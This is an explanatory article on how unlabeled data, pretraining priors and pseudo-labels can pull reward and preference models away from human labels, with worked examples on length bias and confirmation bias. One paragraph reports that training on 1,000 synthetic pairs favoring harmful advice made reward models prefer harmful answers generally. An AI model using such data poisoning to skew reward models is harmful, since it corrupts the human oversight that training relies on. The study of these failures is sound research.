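# When Unlabeled Data Overrides Human Labels in Reward and Preference Models

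## How can data without labels change what a reward model learns from people?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on human judgments, usually records of which of two answers a person preferred, so that answers people like get higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or to pick the best of several drafts. A similar model, called a preference model, takes two answers and returns the probability that a person would choose one over the other.

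Human judgments are a small part of what shapes a reward model. Developers build it on a language model already trained on a huge body of text, and some train it further on answers that nobody has judged. This unlabeled data often improves the reward model's scores, but it can also push them away from what the labelers chose, and the error then carries over to any system that learns from the scores.

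### How a comparison becomes a score

In a typical labeling task, a person sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the larger public efforts in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Over 6,400 annotators compared answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Three to five people judged every pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce such a scale to a winner and a loser before training, and that the winner need not be correct, only better than the other answer.

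The reward model is a language model with a small addition. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), developers added a linear layer that outputs a single number to a language model with 72 billion parameters, then trained the result on human comparisons.

The usual training rule goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

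P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training tries to reduce the loss, which for one labeled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils on top of Mont Blanc. One answer is about 85 °C, with an explanation that air pressure falls with height. The other is just "100 °C". If the model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability of the accurate answer is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the labeler picks the accurate answer and 1.17 if the labeler picks the wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to widen the gap in favor of the labeler's choice, and at a gap of 2 the loss falls to 0.13.

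The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the labels do not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. This matters once training includes unlabeled data.

### Few labels, much text

Comparing answers takes people time, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars. The collection that Wang and colleagues released has 40,476 pairs. Recording only which answer won gives at most one bit per pair, so the human judgments come to at most about five kilobytes. The conversations and both answers come to perhaps 60 million tokens (the word pieces that language models process), assuming four characters per token. Dolma, an open corpus for training language models that *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) cites, has three trillion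 tokens, about 50,000 times as many as the text in that collection.

Unlabeled answers are also easy to get, because a language model can generate them on demand. The gap between the amounts of labeled and unlabeled data is largest for reward models that learn one person's taste. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used real people's comparisons, with 25 to 150 labeled pairs for each user they trained on and shared pools of 3,166 to 149,632 unlabeled answers.

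### Three ways in

During pretraining, before any human comparisons, a language model learns to predict text. This gives the network internal features, and human labels then adjust how those features affect the reward model's score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two different base models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the resulting reward models favored different values.

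Unlabeled data can also change a reward model through pseudo-labels, which are predictions that a model makes and then trains on as if a person had made them. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a small labeled share of their data and had it predict the winner of every remaining pair. They kept the predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, retrained it on the labels and those predictions together, and repeated the cycle. *SURF* (2022) had earlier applied much the same procedure to agents that learn by trial and error. The threshold is meant to filter out bad guesses, but a model can be confident in a wrong prediction. Retraining then reinforces the mistake, a tendency researchers call confirmation bias.

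A consistency loss penalizes the model when two of its own outputs disagree, so it needs no judgment of which answer is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase each answer and penalized the squared difference between the two versions' scores. On ordinary chat, accuracy on altered text rose from 78.3 to 82.6 percent, while accuracy on the unaltered benchmark fell from 93.6 to 90.5. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, though. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), penalizing the variance of scores across paraphrased instructions improved accuracy too. But a model that gave every answer the same score would incur neither penalty, so it still needs labels to learn which answers should score higher.

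Pseudo-labels and consistency losses both fit one formula:

total loss = label loss + λ × unlabeled loss

The label loss is the average over the pairs that people judged. The unlabeled loss is either the average over pseudo-labels or the consistency penalty, and λ sets its weight. Xu and colleagues weight the label loss by α and the unlabeled loss by 1 − α, with α between 0.6 and 0.8 in their main runs, which corresponds to a λ between 0.25 and 0.67. He and colleagues don't choose a weight. They pool the pseudo-labeled pairs with the human-labeled ones and count each pair equally, so the balance depends on how many predictions clear the threshold. Pretraining has no term in the formula, but it supplies the starting parameters. These have a good deal of influence on the final parameters because training on comparisons tends to be short (a single pass through the data in *Nemotron-Cascade*).

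A model can learn about preferences from unlabeled text only if some assumption connects the text to the labels. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, review a result that explains why. If the factors that produce the inputs are independent of those that produce the labels, a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule learns nothing about the labels from unlabeled inputs, however many it gets. The most common assumption is that items close to each other probably deserve the same label. When this is false, adding unlabeled data can make the learner worse.

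### Why the labels leave several rules open

Suppose labelers compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the accurate one. In 90 pairs the accurate answer is also the longer one, as in the Mont Blanc pair. In the other ten it is the shorter one. For example, when the question is whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the accurate answer is "No, Canberra is" and the other is a long, confident paragraph that gets it wrong. Suppose also that the model gives an answer *a* points for being accurate plus *b* points for being the longer of the two.

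On the 90 pairs the gap is *a* + *b*, so any rule with *a* + *b* = 2 has the same loss there, 0.127. This includes a pure accuracy rule (*a* = 2, *b* = 0), a pure length rule (*a* = 0, *b* = 2), and a rule that penalizes accuracy (*a* = −1, *b* = 3). Only the ten conflict pairs, where the gap is *a* − *b*, distinguish these rules. Over all 100 pairs, the accuracy rule has a lower average loss than the length rule, 0.127 against 0.327.

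Pseudo-labels from an early version of the model can favor the length rule. Length is easy to detect, so that version may well have learned it first. If it then labels a further pool with the same mix of pairs, it always marks the longer answer as the winner, and the losses on this pool are reversed: 0.127 for the length rule and 0.327 for the accuracy rule. At λ = 1 the two rules tie. At any larger weight the length rule has the lower total loss, even though the accuracy rule fits every human label.

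*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in real preference data, so a reward model can treat length as a sign of quality. The labels record which answer people chose but not why, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls "causal ambiguity". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models often favor longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing of substance. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the scores of two reward models correlated with answer length at 0.37 and 0.27. These correlations are weaker evidence of a length bias, since some longer answers are better.

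More labels would narrow the set of rules a reward model could learn, but two rules can agree on every pair that people have judged and still differ on one that nobody has. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each on the same human comparisons. On held-out summarization and dialogue pairs, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs were given 16 candidate answers, they chose a different best one more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers significantly lower than models from the same run did, which suggests the candidates were not simply nearly tied. The labels cannot explain these differences because they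 were the same for every model.

Reward models trained on the same data can differ even when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from one base model on one data set, and the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers varied substantially from model to model.

Unlabeled data sometimes affects what the labels leave undetermined. Xu and colleagues' method gives pseudo-labels to single answers, so it has to compare scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the overall score level for each prompt. Adding only the unlabeled term lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues also pushed the two scores in each labeled pair to average zero, the same term raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Pushing the average to zero made almost no difference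 without unlabeled data.

### What counts as an override

An override is a model's judgment that goes against the labels people gave and would have been the same if they had given the opposite labels. Suppose a model is trained twice from the same base model and on the same unlabeled data, but with the relevant human labels reversed the second time. If those labels decided its judgment of a new pair, that judgment will reverse too; otherwise, it will stay the same. The source of an override may be the pseudo-labels, a consistency loss, or the model's prior, which is what it would judge before any human label.

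Reversing the labels on only the ten conflict pairs in the example tests whether a model's judgments of accuracy come from people. If the model favors the long wrong answer whichever way those ten labels point, they do not. Reversing all 100 labels is not enough, because a model that relies on length alone will then learn to favor short answers, so the labels will have changed its judgments without teaching it anything about accuracy.

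Random noise does not have the same effect. Xu and colleagues also flipped a growing share of their labels, up to one half, and accuracy fell as the share rose. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information about people's preferences, yet their method still scored 6.69 points higher than the strongest competing method. The content of the labels can't explain that lead, but pretrained features, the unlabeled pool, or chance across five runs might.

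A small set of labels can also determine what a reward model prefers, at least when the base model starts out with almost no preference either way. This was the case in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), where training on 1,000 synthetic pairs that favored harmful advice on topics such as medicine and personal finance was enough to make reward models favor harmful answers to general questions too. A control group that learned a harmless preference under the same settings showed no such transfer.

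A reward model returns a score for any answer, even one that no label bears on. Such a score fills a gap in the labels rather than overriding them, because it contradicts no human judgment. For example, the multilingual part of the data from Wang and colleagues covers 13 languages, but not Swahili. A model trained on that data will still score answers in Swahili, and much of how it scores them must come from pretraining.

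When a reward model corrects a labeling mistake, it looks more like it is overriding people's labels. Suppose a tired labeler clicks the wrong button on one of the ten conflict pairs, but the trained model still scores the accurate answer higher. The model disagrees with that label because it has learned from the other nine. If all ten labels were reversed, its judgment should reverse too, so people's choices still determine what it learns. Wang and colleagues correct some of these mistakes before training by keeping only the three judgments that agree most.

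The worrying case is a model that contradicts labelers who meant what they chose. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set that may contain such cases, made up of real comparisons in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A model that favors the longer answer there disagrees with those people, but showing whether unlabeled data is responsible requires reversing the labels. A model can also conflict with people who have good reason to want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods for removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts of that kind.

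A label alone doesn't show whether a labeler made a mistake or a considered choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The label is the same whether the labeler missed the error and would change the choice on seeing it, or noticed the error and cared more about the tone. A written reason, like those Wang and colleagues asked for, would sometimes show which was the case.

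## When does the unlabeled part of training outweigh the labels?

A prior can outweigh human labels simply because it counts for more judgments than people have made. Statisticians can express this with a Beta distribution, which describes a belief about a rate as if it rested on a number of past judgments. Suppose a model starts with a prior worth 200 judgments about response style A, 160 of them in A's favor. It expects people to prefer A 80 percent of the time. People then make ten comparisons and prefer A in only three. Bayes' rule adds the new counts to the old ones:

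(160 + 3) / (200 + 10) = 163 / 210 ≈ 0.78

If people had preferred A in seven of the ten comparisons instead, the estimate would be 167/210, or about 0.80. The model ranks A higher in both cases, so this is an override.

More labels would eventually change the result. If people keep preferring A 30 percent of the time, the estimate after *n* human comparisons is (160 + 0.3*n*) / (200 + *n*), which falls below one half once *n* exceeds 300. If people preferred A 45 percent of the time, it would take more than 1,200 comparisons. With a prior worth only 20 judgments, 16 of them for A, just over 30 comparisons at the 30 percent rate would be enough.

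A neural network does not store such a count, so "200 judgments" only describes how hard its prediction is to change. A strong prior can be justified. If 200 people really had made those judgments, it would be right to pool them with the new ones. But the calculation gives the 200 the same weight when they come from pretraining or pseudo-labels.

### When the unlabeled part grows too

Enough human labels will overcome any prior of fixed size, but they may not overcome pseudo-labels, because a developer who collects more human comparisons can also generate more unlabeled answers. Suppose people make a share *s* of all the judgments and prefer A 30 percent of the time, while pseudo-labels make up the rest and favor A 80 percent of the time. As the data grows, the estimated preference for A approaches 0.3*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*). This is below one half only if people make more than 60 percent of the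 judgments. At any smaller share, the estimate stays above one half however many people take part.

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, analyzed how this can happen without pseudo-labels. A mixture model assumes that the data come from several groups, such as good answers and bad answers, each with its own typical features. It gives a probability to an answer's features X together with its label Y. Adding up over the possible labels gives the probability of the features alone, so the model can also learn from answers that nobody has judged. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable. As the data grow, with a share *s* of it labeled, those parameters approach the ones that maximize

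*s* · E[log p(X, Y | θ)] + (1 − *s*) · E[log p(X | θ)]

where E is the average over the true distribution of the data. Dividing by *s* and changing the sign turns this into the earlier formula for total loss, with λ = (1 − *s*)/*s*. If 1 percent of the answers have labels, the unlabeled term has a weight of 99.

That weight does no harm if some setting of the model's θ matches the true distribution. No other setting can then have a higher average log probability, with or without labels, so both terms peak at the same θ whatever the value of *s*. Unlabeled data then only reduces random error in the estimate, although the model still needs a few labels to tell which group is the good one. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect* (Sinha and Belkin) describes this as the simplest and best understood case.

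If the family is wrong, the two terms usually peak at different parameters. The labeled term peaks at those that best describe answers and labels together, and the unlabeled term peaks at those that best describe the answers alone. As *s* falls, the solution moves toward the unlabeled term's peak, where the model may predict labels poorly. Cozman and colleagues attribute the damage to bias, the part of the error that more data of the same kind does not remove. The move can also happen to improve predictions, so unlabeled data is risky but not always harmful when the family is wrong.

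### Clusters that follow length

Suppose each answer has three yes-or-no features: whether it is long, whether it has headings, and whether it is accurate. Each feature is present in half the answers. Length and headings match in 90 percent of answers (long with headings or short without), and accuracy is unrelated to either. People rate individual answers as good or bad, and their ratings match accuracy 90 percent of the time. The model assumes two classes of equal size and treats the three features as independent within each class. The independence assumption is false because long answers tend to have headings in both classes.

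Compare two settings of this model. In the accuracy setting, a good answer is accurate with probability 0.9, and the other two features are coin flips. In the length setting, a good answer is long with probability 0.947 and has headings with the same probability, which reproduces the 90 percent match, while accuracy is a coin flip. Bad answers mirror good ones in both settings. The average log probabilities are:

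| Setting | Per labeled answer | Per unlabeled answer | Agreement with labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.40 | −2.08 | 90% |
| Length | −4.38 | −1.71 | 50% |

The length setting gains 0.37 on each unlabeled answer and loses 1.98 on each labeled one, so about 5.4 unlabeled answers cancel out one labeled answer. Once labels cover less than about 16 percent of the data, the length setting has the higher likelihood, even though it predicts people's choices no better than chance. Milder versions of the length setting overtake the accuracy setting at a higher share of labels. For example, a setting in which good answers are long with probability 0.83 already has the higher likelihood when labels cover 20 percent of the data. Only the share of labels matters, so 400 labels among 40,000 answers give the same result as 40,000 among 4 million.

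One fix is to let each class contain several clusters, such as long good answers and short good answers. Another is to give the unlabeled term less weight. SSPO, a method for learning preferences from few labels, shifts weight from the human labels toward pseudo-labels during training.

*Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (Liu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar mismatch using self-training. The data points form two clusters, but the class boundary does not run between them. Self-training produced a severely overconfident model that classified poorly in regions with only unlabeled points.

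### What people's preferences would have to look like

Semi-supervised learning uses labeled and unlabeled data together. Mey and Loog set out the assumptions behind it. When the labels are preferences, these become assumptions about what people like.

The smoothness assumption is that nearby items share a label, so whether it holds depends on how the model measures closeness. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" differ by one word, but a labeler who wants the right answer will give them opposite labels.

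Methods that rely on the cluster assumption use unlabeled data to find groups, then assume one label fits each group. This is reasonable if, for example, the groups separate answers that address the question from answers that ignore it, but it fails if they separate long answers from short ones and people care about accuracy. Some methods apply a similar idea by linking similar items in a graph, and with very few labels they can give almost every item nearly the same score.

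Low-density separation puts the boundary between classes where there are few items. In a set of comparisons, that would mean few near-ties. But two answers from the same language model are often about equally good, so near-ties are probably common. A method that moves its boundary away from them will turn them into confident preferences.

A less common assumption is that the data have two "views", each sufficient for predicting the label. In a coding answer, for example, the views might be the explanation and the program. Unlabeled answers can then help by showing where judgments based on the two views disagree. But if people care whether the explanation matches the program, neither view alone is enough to predict the label.

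When the right assumptions do hold, a few labels go a long way. Mey and Loog review a result by Philippe Rigollet about a learner that knows the clusters and gives each one the majority label of its labeled members. Its excess error, compared with the best possible rule, is at most

2 Σ δᵢ e^(−*n*δᵢ²/2)

where *n* is the number of labels and δᵢ measures how large cluster *i* is and how consistently its items get the same label. With two equal clusters and 90 percent agreement in each, δᵢ is 0.4, and 100 labels bring the bound down to about 0.0005. Finding the clusters is expensive, however: to keep this rate, the number of unlabeled items has to grow exponentially with the number of labels. And the bound does not apply to the length clusters above, because the best label changes within each one.

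Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Sued (2018), in *On semi-supervised learning*, prove that a form of self-training matches the best possible rule as the unlabeled data grow, even though the number of human labels stays fixed. The algorithm repeatedly looks at the unlabeled points near labeled ones and labels the one it can classify most clearly. The proof requires a low-density region between the classes and starting labels that all agree with the best possible rule. Preference labels rarely meet the second condition, since people disagree and make mistakes. In a test on recordings of spoken letters, the algorithm's performance depended strongly on which examples had labels at the start.

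Mey and Loog describe an argument by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues that unlabeled inputs can help when the label causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms, but not when the features cause the label. In ordinary preference data, a person reads an answer and then reacts to it, so the features cause the label. This suggests that unjudged answers reveal little about what people like. The direction reverses when a developer asks a language model to write a deliberately bad answer, because the label then comes before the answer.

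The reason an item has no label also matters. Many methods assume that labels are missing completely at random, so that labeled and unlabeled items come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues consider a weaker condition, in which the two groups may contain different items, but an item with given features would get the same label in either group. If that condition fails too, the labels are not a reliable guide to the unlabeled items. Preference data could easily violate it. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed too much. If a developer put such pairs back as unlabeled data, their labels would be missing because of how people had judged them.

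### How much unlabeled data can be worth

Without some link between inputs and labels, semi-supervised learning is "an impossible endeavour", according to *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016).

Shai Ben-David and colleagues conjectured in 2008 that, without assumptions about the data, even complete knowledge of the inputs reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. According to Mey and Loog, a slightly altered version holds when one of the rules the learner considers fits the labels perfectly and the set of rules has limited complexity, but it fails for some sets of unlimited complexity. If every possible labeling of a finite set of items is allowed, even the constant-factor reduction disappears, because knowing the labels of some items doesn't help predict the others.

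A constant factor can still be large. Mey and Loog give the example of two classes that each lie on their own concentric sphere. A learner that finds the spheres from unlabeled data needs only one label for each, while a learner without that data needs more labels as the number of dimensions grows. The saving depends entirely on each sphere containing a single class.

*Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023) derives how many labeled items an unlabeled item is worth when the clusters in the data match the classes perfectly. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud whose center lies *m* standard deviations from the midpoint between the two. In the worst case, the best achievable excess error shrinks in proportion to 1 / (*n*_l + *m*²*n*_u), where *n*_l and *n*_u are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled items. An unlabeled item is worth about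 *m*² labeled ones, so if *m* is 0.1, it takes about 100 unlabeled items to match one labeled item.

Therefore, no method can improve on the error rates of both simpler approaches, using only the labels or finding the clusters first and using the labels only to name them. Switching to whichever approach is better achieves the best possible rate. These rates ignore constant factors, so a method can still have lower error than both, as self-training did in experiments on real data.

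### Methods that promise to do no harm

Some researchers have tried to build learners that use unlabeled data but never do worse than training on the labels alone. Yu-Feng Li and Zhi-Hua Zhou's S4VM, which Mey and Loog describe, finds several boundaries that pass through low-density regions. It treats each one as possibly correct and picks the one with the largest worst-case gain over the labels-only classifier. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates labels the unlabeled items correctly, so it depends on the assumption that the true boundary passes through a low-density region.

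Krijthe and Loog (2015), in *Implicitly Constrained Semi-Supervised Least Squares Classification*, make no such assumption. Their method considers every possible labeling of the unlabeled items, including fractional ones, and the classifier each would produce. It keeps the classifier that best fits the human labels. They prove that this never increases the expected squared error for a model with one feature and no intercept when the distribution of inputs is known. On a diabetes data set, the average error rate was 32 percent with labels alone, 33 percent with self-training and 31 percent with their method. Self-training did worse than labels alone in 16 of 20 repeats, and their method did worse in two.

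Squared error makes this possible because it also penalizes overshooting. If labels are 0 or 1 and the model predicts 1.5 for an unlabeled item, a prediction of 1 would have a lower error whichever label is true. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalize overshooting; it keeps falling as the gap in favor of the labeler's choice widens. In *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016), Krijthe and Loog study whether losses of this general kind allow a guarantee that holds for every possible labeling of the unlabeled data.

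When a reward model trains only a linear layer on fixed features, adding unlabeled pairs cannot be guaranteed to improve on the labels-only model. That model already has the lowest possible loss on the human labels, so changing it cannot reduce that loss. If the change alters the score gap on an unlabeled pair, one of the two possible labels would raise the loss on that pair. If every such pair has that label, the new model is worse overall. The only way to rule this out is to leave the score gaps on the unlabeled pairs unchanged.

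Weaker guarantees are still possible, but "safe" has several definitions, which *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) compares. One method guarantees accuracy on the unlabeled items under the low-density assumption, while another guarantees only that the loss on the labeled training items is no higher. A reward model could satisfy the second guarantee and still judge new answers badly.

Unlabeled data can also make an estimate more precise without supplying any verdicts. In *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025) construct an estimator that, in large samples, is at least as precise as the labels-only estimate it starts from. It can improve on that estimate only when the quantity of interest depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose people prefer style A in 80 percent of 60 coding comparisons and 40 percent of 40 writing comparisons,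 or 64 percent overall. If a large unlabeled pool shows that users ask about coding and writing equally often, weighting the two topics equally gives a better estimate of 60 percent, still based only on human judgments.

The same framework covers prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions on unlabeled items and corrects them with human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average prediction on the unlabeled items plus the average difference between label and prediction on the labeled ones. If the model predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time on both labeled and unlabeled items, but the labelers prefer it 30 percent of the time, the estimate is 0.8 + (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.3. It stays at 0.3 however large the unlabeled pool is, whereas simply pooling labels and predictions would move it toward 0.8 as the pool grew. The correction requires the labeled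 items to be representative of the pool.

Developers can also use human labels to choose how much weight to give unlabeled data. They train models with several weights on the unlabeled term, including zero, and keep the one that best predicts a held-out set of human judgments. Mey and Loog report that, for one such method, the error added by choosing this way shrinks roughly as ln(*n*)/*n* with *n* held-out labels. They also suspect that testing an assumption directly would take about as many labels as learning a good rule without it. For a reward model, the held-out set needs enough pairs in which accuracy and length conflict, or a rule based on length will pass.

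Trying a weight of zero on the unlabeled data is especially worthwhile with pretrained models. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) compared methods for adapting large pretrained image models across 12 settings. With careful tuning of every method, training on only a few labeled images per class matched or beat methods that also used a large unlabeled set. The pretrained models may already have learned much of what they could learn from the unlabeled images. The study did not test reward models.

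## How do a model's early mistakes become its own evidence?

In the earlier example, people preferred style A only 30 percent of the time, while the pseudo-labels favored it a fixed 80 percent of the time. In practice, the model being trained produces the pseudo-labels, so they change as it learns, and it can become more confident in its early mistakes.

### Why each step pushes outward

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes a simple form of self-training for neural networks. The network first trains on human labels alone, then on those labels and its own pseudo-labels together. At every update, it recalculates the pseudo-labels by taking the most probable class for each unlabeled item. The weight on the pseudo-labels (λ in the earlier formula) rises slowly from zero to 3. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs training even on the labeled data. Many later versions keep only predictions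 above a confidence threshold, as He and colleagues did for reward models.

For a pair of answers, let *d* be the score of A minus the score of B, and let *p* = σ(*d*) be the probability that A wins. The label *y* is 1 if A won and 0 if B did. The derivative of the loss with respect to *d* is *p* − *y*, and training moves *d* the opposite way, in proportion to

*y* − *p*

A human label can push the gap *d* in either direction, but a pseudo-label pushes it further toward the side the prediction is already on. When *p* is above one half, the pseudo-label is 1 and pushes *d* up by 1 − *p*. When *p* is below one half, the pseudo-label is 0 and pushes *d* down by *p*.

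Now suppose that people judge some pairs of one kind and always choose B, while the model starts out favoring A on all pairs of that kind. If human labels make up a share *h* of the judgments, the average push is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *p*) − *hp* = 1 − *h* − *p*

which is zero at *p* = 1 − *h*. With one human label for every nine pseudo-labels, the model settles at a 90 percent probability for A, although every person chose B. Had it started just below one half, the pseudo-labels would have favored B too, and *p* would have fallen toward zero. As long as people make fewer than half of the judgments, the starting point decides the outcome.

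Pseudo-labeling is closely related to entropy minimization. The entropy of a prediction, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is one half and zero when the prediction is certain. Reducing it moves the gap *d* in proportion to *d* · *p*(1 − *p*), which always has the same sign as *d*, so the gap widens. The push is largest when *p* is about 0.82. Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* adds this entropy to the label loss with a weight λ and shows that setting λ = 1 gives a form of self-training.

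Both methods reward confident predictions, which helps when the classes are well separated. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, pseudo-labels cut the error rate in Lee's experiment from 21.9 to 16.2 percent. With 600 labels, they lowered the average entropy on the unlabeled digits from 0.0349 to 0.0067. But entropy would fall just as much if the network became equally confident in wrong answers.

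Grandvalet and Bengio also tested data with two clusters of points and a true class boundary running through the middle of each, so certainty didn't help locate the boundary. They chose λ by checking predictions against held-out labels, which gave values near zero, and the method did about as well as training on labels alone. A mixture model on the same data got steadily worse as the number of unlabeled points increased.

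### Certainty grows on the wrong predictions

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave a network 500 labeled images and about 44,500 unlabeled ones. After ten passes through the labeled images, the network began training on its own predictions for the rest, which it updated after every pass.

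These pseudo-labels were probabilities instead of hard choices. A label equal to the current prediction doesn't change that prediction, because *y* − *p* is then zero, but the team also used an entropy penalty, which does. The network learned to fit its own labels closely and had high training accuracy, but its error on held-out images was 52 percent. Its wrong predictions became much more confident during training.

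Two changes reduced the problem. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, so that a mix of 70 percent dog and 30 percent truck gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 truck. This discourages extreme confidence. The other change concerned the batches of 100 images used for each update. With 500 labels, a batch contained only about one labeled image on average, so the pseudo-labels dominated the loss. The team raised this to at least 16. The error rates on held-out images, in percent, were:

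| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Models trained without any unlabeled images had error rates of about 44 percent with 500 labels and 19 percent with 4,000. The comparison is rough because those runs used different test images and extra measures against overfitting, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labeling helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500.

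The remedies have limits. Filling 64 of the 100 places with labeled images raised the error again, to 19.4 percent. A different network with 500 labels still had an error of 29.5 percent with both changes. Its error fell to 10.9 percent when the team also switched off random parts of the network during training and varied the colors of the images.

### When the starting labels are very few

*Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) examined how confirmation bias changes as labels become scarcer. The experiment applied FlexMatch, which adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, to points in two interlocking crescents. The pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. In a run of 200 training steps, the method made only slight corrections after the first 25.

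Wen and colleagues then clustered the points to get better pseudo-labels and used them for a short stretch of training. The earlier they used these labels, the more it helped. This fits the calculation above, in which a small change at the start can move a prediction to the other side of one half.

The choice of labeled examples matters for the same reason. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 85 percent over four random choices of images. With the most typical image of each class, median accuracy was 78 percent, and with outliers it was 10 percent, the same as guessing. Even with the same 40 labels, the error rate ranged from 5.5 to 13.3 percent across random seeds.

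Reward models for individual users can be in a similar position. Some users in Xu and colleagues' data had 25 labeled pairs. If accuracy and length conflict in a tenth of a user's pairs, only two or three labels show whether that user cares about accuracy or length.

### Why a confidence threshold misses systematic errors

A confidence threshold removes the mistakes that a model is unsure about. Sohn and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.25 to 0.99 while training with 250 labeled examples. By the end of training, 6.4 percent of the model's labels that passed the threshold were wrong at 0.25, compared with 2.1 percent at 0.99. Test error was lowest, at 4.8 percent, with a threshold of 0.95.

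The same overall share of wrong labels can come from scattered errors or from errors that all follow one rule. Correct labels on similar items tend to outnumber scattered errors, but there may be few such correct labels when the errors follow one rule.

Here is one round of self-training with invented numbers. As before, people chose the accurate answer in all 100 labeled pairs, and it is the shorter one in ten. An early version of the reward model gives 0.5 points for accuracy and 2 points for being the longer answer. It then judges 1,000 unlabeled pairs, and the developer keeps every prediction with a probability of at least 0.8:

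| Unlabeled pairs | Number | Model's choice | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 720 | Accurate answer | 0.92 | Yes |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 80 | Inaccurate answer | 0.82 | Yes |
| Answers are equally long | 200 | Accurate answer | 0.62 | No |

The threshold lowers the share of correct pseudo-labels from 92 percent to 90 percent. It discards 200 labels, all of them correct, which were the only ones the model had based on accuracy alone. The remaining 800, including the 80 wrong ones, all favor the longer answer.

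Next, the developer retrains the model on the 100 human labels and the 800 pseudo-labels, counting each equally. On pairs where the accurate answer is shorter, ten human labels favor the accurate answer and 80 pseudo-labels favor the longer one, so *h* is 1/9. The model's probability for the long, inaccurate answer rises from 0.82 to 0.89, whereas training on the ten human labels alone would have pushed it toward zero. In the next round, the model produces the same 80 wrong labels with more confidence. This is an override because the model would favor the longer answer whichever answer people had chosen in those ten pairs.

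A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have excluded the 80 wrong labels, so only the human labels would have determined the model's preference on those pairs. This works only if the model is not yet very confident. If it had given 0.8 points for accuracy and 3.2 for length, its probability on the wrong labels would have been 0.92, and they would have passed the threshold. Retraining would still have lowered that probability to 0.89, so the threshold would have excluded those labels in the next round.

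A larger pool removes this protection. With 10,000 unlabeled pairs in the same mix, there are 800 wrong pseudo-labels against the same ten human labels, and the probability settles at about 0.99. Wrong labels that once passed a threshold of 0.95 would then stay in the training data. In general, such labels stay if the threshold is below 1 − *h*, so collecting more unlabeled answers without more human labels makes any given threshold less useful.

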